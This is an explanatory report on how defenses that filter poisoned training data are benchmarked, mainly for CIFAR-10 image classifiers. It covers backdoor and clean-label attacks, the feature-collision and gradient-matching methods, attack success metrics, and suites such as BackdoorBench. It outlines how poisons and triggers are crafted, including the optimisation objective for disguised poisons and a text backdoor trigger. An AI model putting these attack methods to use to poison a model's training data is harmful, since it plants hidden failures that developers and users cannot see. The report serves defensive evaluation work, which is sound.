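# Benchmark Comparisons of Filters Against Poisoned Training Data

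## What a poisoning filter does and how one is scored

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters or adds some training examples, and a developer who unknowingly trains on them produces a model that misbehaves in a way the attacker planned. The threat exists because developers now gather images and text from the web in quantities that nobody can check by hand. A poisoning filter is a defense that tries to find the poisoned examples and delete them, either before or during training.

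Most published filters protect image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Researchers compare the filters by poisoning a standard dataset, usually CIFAR-10. It has 50,000 small training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, plus 10,000 test images that the model never trains on. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, so an attacker who poisons 500 of the training images creates a poison rate of 1%.

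### What an attacker can do with the images

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, calls this indiscriminate poisoning, though it is more commonly called an availability attack. It usually takes more than 500 images. In a test in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to about 70%. The model's owner can at least notice the problem, because the test scores are poor.

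A targeted attack makes a model misclassify one input chosen by the attacker without changing its test scores. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. The attacker poisons a small part of the training set so that one specific bag will pass as safe. The operators test the system on ordinary bags, find that it works and deploy it, but it fails when the attacker's bag arrives.

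A backdoor attack makes a model misbehave on any input that carries a certain pattern, called the trigger, instead of on a single input. The standard example is the street-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which read stop signs as speed limits whenever the sign carried a special sticker. Triggers also work in text. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labeled them negative, and the trained model then misread positive reviews that ended with it. Besides poisoning the training data, the attacker must be able to place the trigger on the input once the model is in use.

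Papers use these names in overlapping ways. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues call the one-input attack "triggerless" and treat both it and the backdoor as targeted misclassification, so a table headed "targeted attacks" may well contain backdoors. In this report, "targeted" always means one chosen input and no trigger.

Attacks also differ in whether the poisoned examples are labeled correctly. Gu's stop signs carried a false label, which makes that attack dirty-label, and anyone who compares the picture with its label can see the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, a picture of a frog still looks like a frog and is still labeled "frog", because the attacker has changed only the pixels, and only slightly. The limit on the change is called the perturbation bound, written ε, and a common value is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness.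 When Zeng and colleagues had professional annotators look for poisons, the annotators missed more than 86% of the ones with altered pixels and correct labels, which is close to chance. Yet Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that the vast majority tried only dirty-label attacks, which are easier to spot.

It is not obvious how a correctly labeled frog can do any harm. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed one way. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those features. Let t be the airplane the attacker wants the model to call a frog, let b be an ordinary frog picture, and let f(x) be the features of an image x. The attacker searches for the image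 x that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls x toward the airplane in feature space. The second, weighted by β, keeps x looking like the frog to a person. Training the last layer on a set of such frogs moves the decision boundary to put them in the frog class, and the nearby airplane ends up in that class too.

This trick depends on the features staying roughly fixed, but they change when the whole network is trained from scratch. For that case, Geiping and colleagues used gradients, which determine the direction in which training on an example moves the network's weights. They adjusted the poisoned images until their combined gradient pointed the same way as the gradient of the airplane labeled "frog". Training on the poisons then has much the same effect as training on the mislabeled airplane, which never appears in the dataset.

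### The four steps of a comparison

Nearly every published comparison follows the same procedure:

1. Poison the data. The experimenter chooses an attack, a target or trigger, and a poison budget (how many images the attacker may change, and by how much), then puts the 500 altered images in place of the originals.
2. Run the filter. It receives the 50,000 images and their labels with no indication of which ones are poisoned. Some filters need more than that, such as a trusted set of images that the defender has already checked, or a figure for how many images to delete.
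3. Train a classifier on whatever is left. In from-scratch training the whole network starts from random weights. In transfer learning only a final layer trains, on top of a frozen network that someone trained earlier on other data.
4. Measure two things on the finished classifier: how often the attack works, and how well the classifier handles ordinary test images.

The experimenter then repeats the run without step 2. The result is the undefended baseline, the figure against which any improvement counts.

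Real filters don't always follow this order strictly. Many need a trained model before they can judge the data, so they first train a backdoored one on the poisoned set, use it to pick out suspects, then discard it and train again on the remaining data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that this lets a small model that takes little compute to train clean the data for a large one of a different design. The final score then depends on step 3 as well as on the filter, so for a fair comparison Qi and colleagues retrained the same kind of network from scratch after every filter they tested.

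### The signals that filters use

Six filters turn up again and again in these comparisons. Each rests on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the spectral signatures filter, which finds the direction v along which the features of all the images in one class vary most. It gives an image x with features R(x) the outlier score ((R(x) − m) · v)², where m is the average of the class's features, and deletes the images with the highest scores. The reasoning is that a trigger is such a strong clue to the label that the network amplifies it, which pushes the poisoned images' features away from those of the rest of their class.

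Activation clustering, Chen and colleagues' method, also works class by class on the features from a network's last hidden layer. It splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one as possibly poisoned. The algorithm produces two clusters even in a class with no poison, so the method needs a further check, such as whether one cluster is much smaller than the other.

Deep k-NN ("k nearest neighbors") targets poisoned images that lie among images of another class in feature space, such as a frog among airplanes. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes the filter, which finds the k images closest to each training image in feature space and drops the training image if its label is not the most common one among them.

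EPIC, introduced by Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, filters images during training. At intervals, it groups the images of each class by their gradients and drops those that are isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that only some poisons are effective, meaning that the attack fails without them, and that these are the ones that become isolated. EPIC therefore aims to remove these rather than every poison.

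Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to pick out a small clean subset of a dataset that other defenses could use as a trusted set. A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, so the method searches for the split of the dataset that makes a model trained on one part do worst on the other. To benchmark it as a filter, researchers instead have to delete the images it ranks as least likely to be clean.

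Confusion Training, from Qi and colleagues, trains a model on the untrusted data together with a small trusted set whose labels are deliberately wrong and change at every step. The wrong labels break the normal link between an image's content and its label, but the link between trigger and label survives because no trusted image carries the trigger. Any image whose given label the model still predicts at the end is therefore suspect.

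A filter may score low in a results table only because the experimenter ran it against an attack it was not designed for. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and Confusion Training are backdoor detectors, and the first and last of the three arguments above don't cover attacks with no trigger. Deep k-NN started out as a defense against targeted clean-label attacks, and it relies on the labels being correct.

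### One name for two measurements

The two scores in step 4 are clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained classifier labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, it is measured over 10,000 images. ASR is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the wanted output, and what counts as an attempt depends on the attack.

For a targeted attack, one attempt is one complete run of the four steps. Each run has a single target image, so it produces one success or failure. To get a percentage, the experimenter has to repeat the run with a new target, new poisons and a newly trained model. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this 20 times for each setting, so their targeted ASR can change only in steps of 5 points. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most of their tests and called that number a compromise, because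 each trial requires retraining a classifier.

Experimenters can test a backdoor thousands of times on one trained classifier. They add the trigger to the test images and count how many the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that F(T(x)) = t given that y ≠ t, where F is the classifier, T(x) is the image x with the trigger added, y is the true class and t is the attacker's class. The condition excludes images already in the attacker's class, since classifying them correctly would look like a successful attack. On CIFAR-10 this removes 1,000 test images and leaves 9,000, the number Han and colleagues used for their backdoor tests.

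Suppose a filter lowers ASR to 10% on both a targeted attack and a backdoor attack. In the targeted case, the attack failed on 18 of 20 classifiers and succeeded on two. In the backdoor case, a single classifier gives the attacker's answer on 900 of 9,000 triggered images, so an attacker whose sticker fails on one sign can try it on another. The baselines also differ, because even after perfect filtering a classifier will put a few triggered images in class t by ordinary error, and some backdoor ASR remains. Tran and colleagues allowed for this by comparing their cleaned models with one trained on clean data. An average that mixes the two kinds of ASR, or a ranking that compares one filter's targeted ASR with another's backdoor ASR, has no clear meaning.

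Two backdoor figures may also not be comparable, because they can be fractions of different totals. Tran and colleagues put the trigger on 1,000 test images of a single class, while Han and colleagues used nine classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues scored backdoors the way they scored targeted attacks, with one patched image per trial. Peri and colleagues reported a defense success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack fails, and counted only sets of poisons that had worked on the undefended model.

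### What a good filter has to do

Han and colleagues set three requirements that a filter must meet together. The attack should fail, the classifier should be about as accurate as one trained on the original clean data, and the filter should delete few images. Because the 500 poisons must be removed, the third requirement in practice means deleting few clean images. Three measures describe these deletions in more detail. Recall is the share of the poisons that the filter removes, precision is the share of removed images that were poisoned, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that the filter removes.

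Any one of these is easy to meet alone. A filter that deletes nothing keeps every clean image and usually doesn't reduce accuracy, because targeted and backdoor attacks are designed to leave accuracy intact, but it doesn't stop any attacks. A filter that keeps only the 2,500 images it scores as safest stops the attack if none of them is poisoned, but it makes the classifier much less accurate. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common network, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and got about 60% accuracy, against 95% with all 50,000.

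The number of deletions is worth reporting alongside accuracy, since a filter can discard a lot of data before accuracy changes. In Han and colleagues' transfer-learning tests, EPIC removed more than 9,000 of the 50,000 images and the classifier was as accurate as before. A table that gives only ASR can also hide a loss of accuracy. Han and colleagues also tested FLARE, which had the lowest ASR of any defense on three of their four backdoor attacks, but the classifiers trained on the data it kept were right only about half the time.

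## Checking that the attack works before crediting the filter

A filter deserves credit only for stopping attacks that would have worked without it, so every comparison needs an undefended baseline. Earlier papers are a poor guide to that baseline, because the same attack can succeed nine times out of ten in one setup and almost never in another. The best-known evidence of this is the benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues presented at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. They wanted to know how far companies were justified in fearing data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning, as a survey of 28 organizations had found.

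### Four attacks with four different tests

Schwarzschild and colleagues began with four clean-label attacks, two targeted and two backdoor:

- Feature collision is the method of Shafahi and colleagues, which gives a frog picture almost the same features as the target airplane.
- Convex polytope surrounds the target with several poisons. The attacker searches for poisons x₁, x₂, … and weights c₁, c₂, … that minimize ½‖f(t) − Σ cⱼf(xⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖², where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The target's features then lie among those of the poisons, and a final layer that puts all the poisons in the frog class will put the target there too.
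- The clean-label backdoor alters each image so that a network finds it hard to classify, then adds a small patch, which is the trigger.
- The hidden trigger backdoor keeps the patch out of the training data. Its poisons look ordinary but have nearly the same features as images that carry the patch.

"Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?" reproduces the original test of each attack as closely as possible, but runs 100 trials and chooses the target and the images to poison at random each time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, convex polytope in 88%, the clean-label backdoor in 86% and the hidden trigger backdoor in 69%.

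These four numbers come from tests with little in common, so they are not a ranking. Feature collision used 50 poisons with no fixed perturbation bound, against a variant of AlexNet, a network design from 2012. Convex polytope used five poisons among 500 images, an ε of 25.5 and a ResNet-18. The clean-label backdoor used 500 poisons and trained a network from scratch, while the hidden trigger backdoor used 800 and retrained only a final layer. The paper that introduced convex polytope compared it with feature collision, but used a different kind of limit for each attack on how far it could change an image. The original experiments were also small, with 30 trials for feature collision, 50 for convex polytope and ten on CIFAR-10 for the hidden trigger backdoor.

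### Changing one thing at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed only one part of each setup. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and a dash marks a test they did not run.

| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| With augmentation, Adam | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| With augmentation, SGD | 51 | 12 or 19 | 1 | 11 |
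| ResNet-18 as victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| ε of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pre-training on other data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Network unknown to attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target image flipped | 7 | 40 | – | – |
| Original pair of classes | 80 | 83 | – | – |

Data augmentation means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, which is standard practice because it raises accuracy. Adam and SGD are two algorithms for updating a network's weights. The original feature collision and convex polytope papers tested their attacks only on networks trained with Adam and without augmentation. With augmentation and SGD, feature collision's success rate fell to 51% and convex polytope's to 19%, or to 12% according to the appendix. Schwarzschild and colleagues attribute the drop to SGD as well as augmentation, but their figures support this only for convex polytope, which dropped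 from 37% under Adam. Feature collision did slightly better under SGD than under Adam, though the difference could be chance.

The victim network mattered even more for feature collision. The AlexNet variant classified only 74% of ordinary test images correctly. On ResNet-18, which reaches 95% accuracy with normal training, the attack worked in 4% of trials. Convex polytope shows no change in that row because its original test already used ResNet-18.

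Tightening ε to 8 cut feature collision's success rate to 7%. Without a fixed limit, the attack had turned a picture of a cat into something unrecognizable, so it was hardly clean-label. It also relied on overlaying the target on each poison at 30% opacity, which can shift a pixel by up to 76 levels out of 255, far beyond a bound of 8. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) had already found in *MetaPoison* that feature collision failed without the overlay, while their own attack still worked.

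Three of the changes bring the test closer to what a real attacker would face. In the original transfer-learning tests, the network had already trained on the same CIFAR-10 images that the attacker later poisoned. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained it first on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, every attack except convex polytope got weaker. When the victim used a different network from the one the poisons were designed for, the two targeted attacks and the hidden trigger backdoor all fell below 20% success. The clean-label backdoor stayed at 86% because its original test already used two different networks. Mirroring the target image left to right, which changes it less than taking a second photograph of the object would, reduced feature collision to 7%.

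The choice of class pairs made less difference than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest when they write that success rates "change dramatically" under random pairs. The original work on feature collision mostly tried to get airplanes classified as frogs, and the work on convex polytope tried to get frogs classified as ships. With random pairs, the success rate rose from 80% to 92% for feature collision and from 83% to 88% for convex polytope, so the original pairs had not made the attacks look stronger.

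Trigger size affected how often the backdoors worked. The hidden trigger backdoor worked in 20% of trials with a patch 3 pixels wide, 33% with 5 pixels and 69% with the original 8. Success also varied with the size of the training set, even at a fixed poison rate.

The four attacks fail under different conditions, so no single correction makes them comparable. Convex polytope lost little strength at an ε of 8 but weakened sharply under augmentation and SGD. The clean-label backdoor kept most of its strength on a new network but lost nearly all of it at an ε of 8. A defense paper that copies an attack's setup but replaces an old network with a modern one may therefore have disabled the attack before the filter runs.

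### The benchmark's rules and results

Schwarzschild and colleagues responded by setting the same conditions for every attack. A seeded random process picks the target and the images to poison, so all attacks are tested on the same 100 cases. No pixel may change by more than 8 levels, and backdoors may use any patch of 5 by 5 pixels.

In the transfer-learning test, the frozen network is a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, and the final layer trains on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each class. 25 of the 2,500 images are poisons. In the from-scratch test, the attacker poisons 500 of the 50,000 training images. A second set of tests uses TinyImageNet, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images, and allows 250 poisons.

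The attacker always gets a copy of one network. In a white-box test, the victim uses the same network. In a black-box test, the victim uses other networks, and the benchmark averages the results over two of them. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the benchmark averages results over three designs, including the attacker's.

If 25 poisons all belong to one class, they make up a tenth of its 250 images. To see whether an attacker could supply that share, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted where the first 100 pictures came from. The most common source supplied between five and 14 of them, depending on the class. They concluded that 25 out of 250 was a large budget for a realistic attacker. The low number also made the benchmark practical for researchers with little computing power.

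They added two newer targeted attacks, Witches' Brew and Bullseye Polytope, to the original four. Witches' Brew is the gradient-matching method of Geiping and colleagues. Bullseye Polytope, from Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), gives every poison in the convex polytope formula the same weight so that the target sits in the middle of them. The table gives the benchmark's attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

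| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
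| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Feature collision scored highest of the original four attacks when each was tested in its own setup, but in this benchmark it reaches at most 22% on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the attacks also changes with the dataset and training setting. Convex polytope beats feature collision in white-box transfer learning on CIFAR-10 but loses to it by 35 points on TinyImageNet. Bullseye Polytope dominates transfer learning, for which Aghakhani and colleagues designed it, but it almost never works in from-scratch training on CIFAR-10, where Witches' Brew leads. Bullseye Polytope leads again in from-scratch training on TinyImageNet, but only by 11 successes to eight, with 25 trials per attack.

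The average success rates also combine very different results across architectures. Witches' Brew succeeded in 45% of from-scratch trials on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. A filter tested on VGG11 would have had only eight successful attacks to stop in every 100 trials.

Rerunning the attack is safer than copying a baseline from this table, because the published figures don't all agree. The paper's appendix lists white-box transfer on CIFAR-10 at 16% for feature collision and 24% for convex polytope, while the main text lists 22% and 33%. On the website that Schwarzschild and colleagues set up for the benchmark, feature collision scores 32% in black-box transfer on TinyImageNet, compared with 2% in the paper.

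The benchmark scores attacks and includes no filters or other defenses. Its website has a leaderboard of the six attacks. To add another, a researcher must craft 100 batches of poisons and post them online so that others can check the results. Public poisons also let researchers test several filters on identical data, and people working on defenses soon borrowed the setups for that purpose.

### Feature collision in later defense papers

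Papers that borrowed the benchmark often changed it. When Yang and colleagues tested EPIC in 2022, they kept the benchmark's cases, but its fixed bound of ε = 8 would have left feature collision too weak to be worth defending against. They replaced the bound with the attack's original, softer penalty on large changes and got an undefended ASR of 40% over 20 trials. In transfer learning, they also let the attacker poison 500 of the full 50,000 images.

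In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) raised ε to 16 and used the same dataset for pre-training and transfer. They acknowledged that this is not true transfer learning but defended it as a worst case. Feature collision succeeded every time in this setup. It also succeeded in all 20 trials in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, where Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) put many attacks and defenses into one framework because results from different papers were hard to compare.

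In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) ran the benchmark's transfer test both as specified and in a modified form. Their defense keeps every training image but adds random noise to each one, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. This process removes most of the attacker's changes. The defense is "certified" because, after the training is repeated many times, it can guarantee mathematically that poisoning below a certain strength won't change a prediction.

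The table lists these results for feature collision. In the last column, the defense for Yang is EPIC, which is a filter, and the other defenses alter the images or the training.

| Test | Undefended ASR | ASR with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, original setup | 92% | – |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, benchmark rules | 22% | – |
| Hong and colleagues, benchmark rules | 13% | 8% |
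| Hong and colleagues, changed rules, white-box | 69% | 0% |
| Hong and colleagues, changed rules, black-box | 2.5% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues, softer penalty | 40% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues, ε of 16 | 100% | 30% |
| Geiping and colleagues, 2021 framework | 100% | 15% |

Liu's defense lowered attack success by 70 points and Geiping and colleagues' by 85, while EPIC could have lowered it by at most 40. Ranked by the last column alone, however, the first two defenses come out at the bottom. The defenses may really differ, but these tests can't show it.

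### What a small drop is worth

Suppose a filter reduces ASR from 15% to 0% over 20 targeted trials. Only three attacks worked without the filter, and the 17 that failed can't show whether it helps. With so few successes, the drop could easily be luck. Even with 100 trials, the filter could lower ASR by at most 15 points, so a good filter and an excellent one would score about the same. The attacks that did succeed may also be fragile. Augmentation alone halved the success of feature collision, so a filter that changes the training run by deleting thousands of clean images might stop a few attacks without finding their poisons.

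The evidence for a filter is much stronger when the attack usually succeeds without it. In the same table where Yang and colleagues report 0% for feature collision under EPIC, EPIC cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% over 100 cases. In Geiping and colleagues' 2021 comparison, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 100% of the time with no defense. Spectral signatures and activation clustering each reduced that to 0%, while adding random noise to the images left it at 90%. However, the experimenters helped both filters by giving them the exact number of poisons to look for.

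The baseline also has to use the same attack strength and training setup as the filtered result. Against gradient matching, the Witches' Brew attack, deep k-NN left an ASR of 21% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 75% in Liu and colleagues'. The undefended baselines were 25% and 75%, so the filter lowered the ASR by only four percentage points in the first case and not at all in the second, despite the large gap between the filtered results. Yang and colleagues used an ε of 8 and trained for 40 passes through the data, while Liu and colleagues used an ε of 16 and 80 passes. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, training for 200 passes instead of 40 raised the undefended ASR from 25% to 45%.

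Some researchers count only the attacks that worked without a defense, so that no filter gets credit for stopping an attack that had already failed. Peri and colleagues did this for deep k-NN. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) did the same for transfer learning in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, so their undefended ASR is 100% by construction. The drawback is that readers can't tell whether the attack usually works or rarely does. If training has a large random element, some of the selected attacks would also fail on a second run with no filter. Rerunning the undefended training with fresh random seeds would measure how often this happens.

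Attacks selected because they succeed can still differ in how hard they are to filter. De Gaspari and colleagues examined 200 poisons from each method and found that a considerable share of the feature-collision poisons were "failed poisons", which have no effect on the trained model, while nearly all the gradient-matching poisons were effective. Averaged over four network designs, deep k-NN let through 8% of the feature-collision attacks, 48% of the gradient-matching ones and 66% of the Bullseye Polytope ones. For spectral signatures, the figures were 3%, 66% and 55%. If they had tested only feature collision, both filters would have looked strong.

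A simple defense is a useful extra control. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) reports experiments with 1% of the training data poisoned, in which saving the images as JPEG files left an attack success rate of at most 1.78%, while EPIC left between 10% and 42%. If ordinary image compression can defeat an attack, a filter's success against the same attack is only weak evidence that the filter is effective.

### Errors that no attacker caused

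Hong and colleagues raised a different objection to the benchmark. Its transfer test trains the final layer on only 2,500 images, and in their rerun the classifier labeled about 70% of ordinary test images correctly. When such a model gets the target wrong, the cause may be poor training rather than poison. As they increased their denoising from the weakest setting to the strongest, accuracy fell from 56% to 27%, and the ASR of the clean-label backdoor rose from 3% to 12%. A stronger defense should not help the attacker, so they attributed the rise to the model's own mistakes.

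A short calculation shows how large the effect is. For a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, a trial counts as a success only if the target lands in the one class the attacker chose. Let a be the classifier's accuracy. With no poison at all, it sends a share 1 − a of images to one of the nine wrong classes. If the experimenter picks the attacker's class at random from those nine, the expected ASR is

(1 − a) / 9

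A model's own errors would produce an attack success rate of 0.6% at 95% accuracy, 3.3% at 70% and 8% at 27%. The five attacks that Hong and colleagues ran at their strongest denoising scored between 6% and 12% in the white-box test, roughly what a model with such low accuracy would produce by itself.

The objection applies much more to some of the benchmark's results than to others. In Hong and colleagues' rerun with no defense, the two backdoors scored 2% and 5%, about what ordinary error would produce. Feature collision scored well above that at 13%, and ordinary error could not explain Bullseye Polytope's 100%. The victim models may have been better in the original benchmark, where Schwarzschild and colleagues report 80% accuracy for ResNet-18 on clean data. At that accuracy, ordinary error would produce a score of about 2%. In from-scratch training, where accuracy is near 95%, most of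 the benchmark's scores of 1% to 3% are so low that the attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

The same calculation helps interpret results for defenses that reduce accuracy. Against Witches' Brew in from-scratch training, Hong and colleagues' denoising cut ASR from 65% to 3% at an accuracy of 72%, and 3% is the rate the formula predicts for an unpoisoned model with that accuracy. At the next denoising strength, ASR rose to 9% while accuracy fell to 46%. Researchers can check this directly by testing a model trained on clean data against the same targets and treating its ASR, rather than zero, as the best a filter can do.

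For their main tests, Hong and colleagues replaced the benchmark's 2,500-image subset with the whole CIFAR-10 training set and used 500 poisons, which raised accuracy in transfer learning to about 93%. They also doubled ε from 8 to 16, because attacks held to 8 had low success rates and, in their view, any defense could beat them. The larger bound lets the attacker alter images more than the benchmark allows, which makes the poisons easier to see.

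The changes raised feature collision from 13% to 69% in the white-box test, but other attacks stayed weak. Convex polytope reached 12%, the hidden trigger backdoor 7% and the clean-label backdoor 1%, and all the black-box attacks in transfer learning stayed at 8% or below. Hong and colleagues left the two backdoors out of their later tests and compared their defense with others on the three attacks that had worked best: Bullseye Polytope, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent, a backdoor for from-scratch training.

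## Suites that run many attacks against many defenses

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared attacks under the same conditions, but researchers proposing defenses still had to design their own comparisons. Other researchers have since written suites that test every defense against the same attacks. In such a suite, one codebase poisons the data, applies each defense and scores the resulting model.

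Three of these suites matter for filters. BackdoorBench measures how well a defense works against many image backdoors as the poison rate, network and dataset change. OpenBackdoor covers backdoors in text. APBench measures how much accuracy a developer can recover from images altered to make them useless for training. None of the three includes a targeted attack, so a researcher who wants to test EPIC against Witches' Brew still has to set up the comparison themselves.

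### BackdoorBench's grid

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *BackdoorBench* because papers on new backdoor methods compared them with few earlier ones, on few models and datasets. They ran each of the first version's eight attacks against each of its nine defenses, and also with no defense, at poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They did this for each of five networks on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs. That makes 8 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 8,000 runs. Wu and colleagues call them all attack-defense pairs, but 800 are baselines with no defense.

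The journal version (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes code for 20 attacks and 32 defenses, and its evaluation used 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defenses. With five poison rates, four networks and four datasets, the full grid would have 15,360 combinations. The paper reports 11,492, partly because some combinations are impossible. A clean-label backdoor alters images of a single class, and each class of CIFAR-100 is 1% of the training set, so it can't reach a poison rate of 5%. Three defenses also need batch normalization layers, which two of the four networks lack. Average scores for different defenses may therefore cover different settings, which is worth checking before comparing them.

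The software has separate modules for attack, defense and evaluation. The attack module poisons the data and trains a network on it. The defense module receives the poisoned data, the backdoored network or both, and some defenses also get a clean 5% of the training data. The evaluation module tests the final network. The project publishes its poisoned datasets, so different teams can test their filters on the same images.

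Two details of the setup affect what a filter's scores mean. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they trained without augmentation, but in the journal version they blame augmentation for networks' slow learning of the small BadNets patch, so anyone reusing the suite should check the configuration files. Eight of the 20 attacks also assume that the attacker controls the training process as well as the data. A developer who filters a dataset and then trains on it doesn't face that attacker, so averages for filters should leave those attacks out.

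### What the scores reward

BackdoorBench reports clean accuracy, ASR, and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. If a defense changes the network's label for a triggered truck from "frog" to "ship", ASR falls but robust accuracy does not rise.

The journal version adds two combined scores. The defense effectiveness rate is

(max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

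with both drops written as fractions and measured from the undefended baseline. The other score, the robust improvement rate, replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in robust accuracy.

A filter that deletes nothing gets 0.5, and one that takes ASR from 100% to zero at no cost in accuracy gets 1. The formula has three quirks:

- It depends on the baseline. If an attack works on only 15% of triggered images, a perfect filter gets 0.575, barely better than no filter.
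- It trades accuracy for security point by point. A filter that cuts ASR from 100% to zero while accuracy falls from 93% to 50% still gets 0.785.
- It ignores harm. If deleting clean images raises ASR, the first term stays at zero and the score is the same as if ASR had not changed.

Robust accuracy also needs careful interpretation. Wu and colleagues found that defenses restored the correct label most fully on CIFAR-10 and least fully on Tiny ImageNet, which they attribute to Tiny ImageNet having 200 classes and CIFAR-10 only ten. Ordinary accuracy must also contribute. Their PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, classifies only 58% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly after normal training, so even a perfect filter would leave many images misclassified.

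The overview in the 2022 paper is more favorable to the defenses than its detailed results. Wu and colleagues plotted accuracy against ASR for each attack-defense pair and concluded that most defenses could reduce the backdoor without much harm to accuracy, because accuracy was similar for most pairs. But similar accuracy doesn't show that a defense reduced the backdoor, since a defense that did nothing would also preserve accuracy. They later report that most defenses failed to remove the backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. The exception was a method that prunes neurons rather than data.

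Results depend on both the attack and the dataset. In the journal version, most defenses scored well against BadNets and poorly against Blended, an older attack that overlays a faint pattern on the whole image. Most also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets. In 2022, several attacks, including BadNets, failed to plant a backdoor in the network EfficientNet-B3, which reached only 65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so any filter would have looked good in those tests.

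### Which of its defenses are filters

Most BackdoorBench defenses repair a trained network instead of screening its training data. Of the nine in the 2022 version, four try to identify poisoned examples, but only spectral signatures and activation clustering fit this report's definition of a filter. The other two, anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and DBD, use the suspected examples differently. ABL collects the examples that a network learns fastest, then trains the network to unlearn them. DBD first trains most of the network without labels, so that false labels can't shape its features, then identifies suspects by how badly the final layer fits them.

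The journal version adds two methods, D-BR and D-ST, which check how much an image's features change when the image is transformed. It also has code for five detectors that search training data: SCAn, Beatrix, SPECTRE, AGPD and STRIP. The paper's analysis of poison rates discusses 15 defenses by name, but none of these five. The suite does not include Deep k-NN, EPIC, Meta-Sift or Confusion Training.

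### Filters at different poison rates

In BackdoorBench's tests on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, ASR rose with the poison rate in most cases after applying spectral signatures, activation clustering, D-BR, D-ST or DBD. Wu and colleagues explain that a filter facing more poisons is likely to miss more of them. The five poison rates tested correspond to 50, 250, 500, 2,500 and 5,000 images. A filter with 90% recall would miss five poisons at the lowest rate and 500 at the highest, which is as many as many published attacks use in total.

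That may not be the only explanation. ASR also rose with the poison rate when there was no defense, so a filter that did nothing would produce the same upward curve. The exact figures for both curves are on the project's leaderboard.

Activation clustering also has a problem at a 10% poisoning rate because it flags the smaller cluster. A dirty-label attack that sends all its poisons to one class puts 5,000 of them beside at most 5,000 clean images, so the poisons are no longer the smaller cluster.

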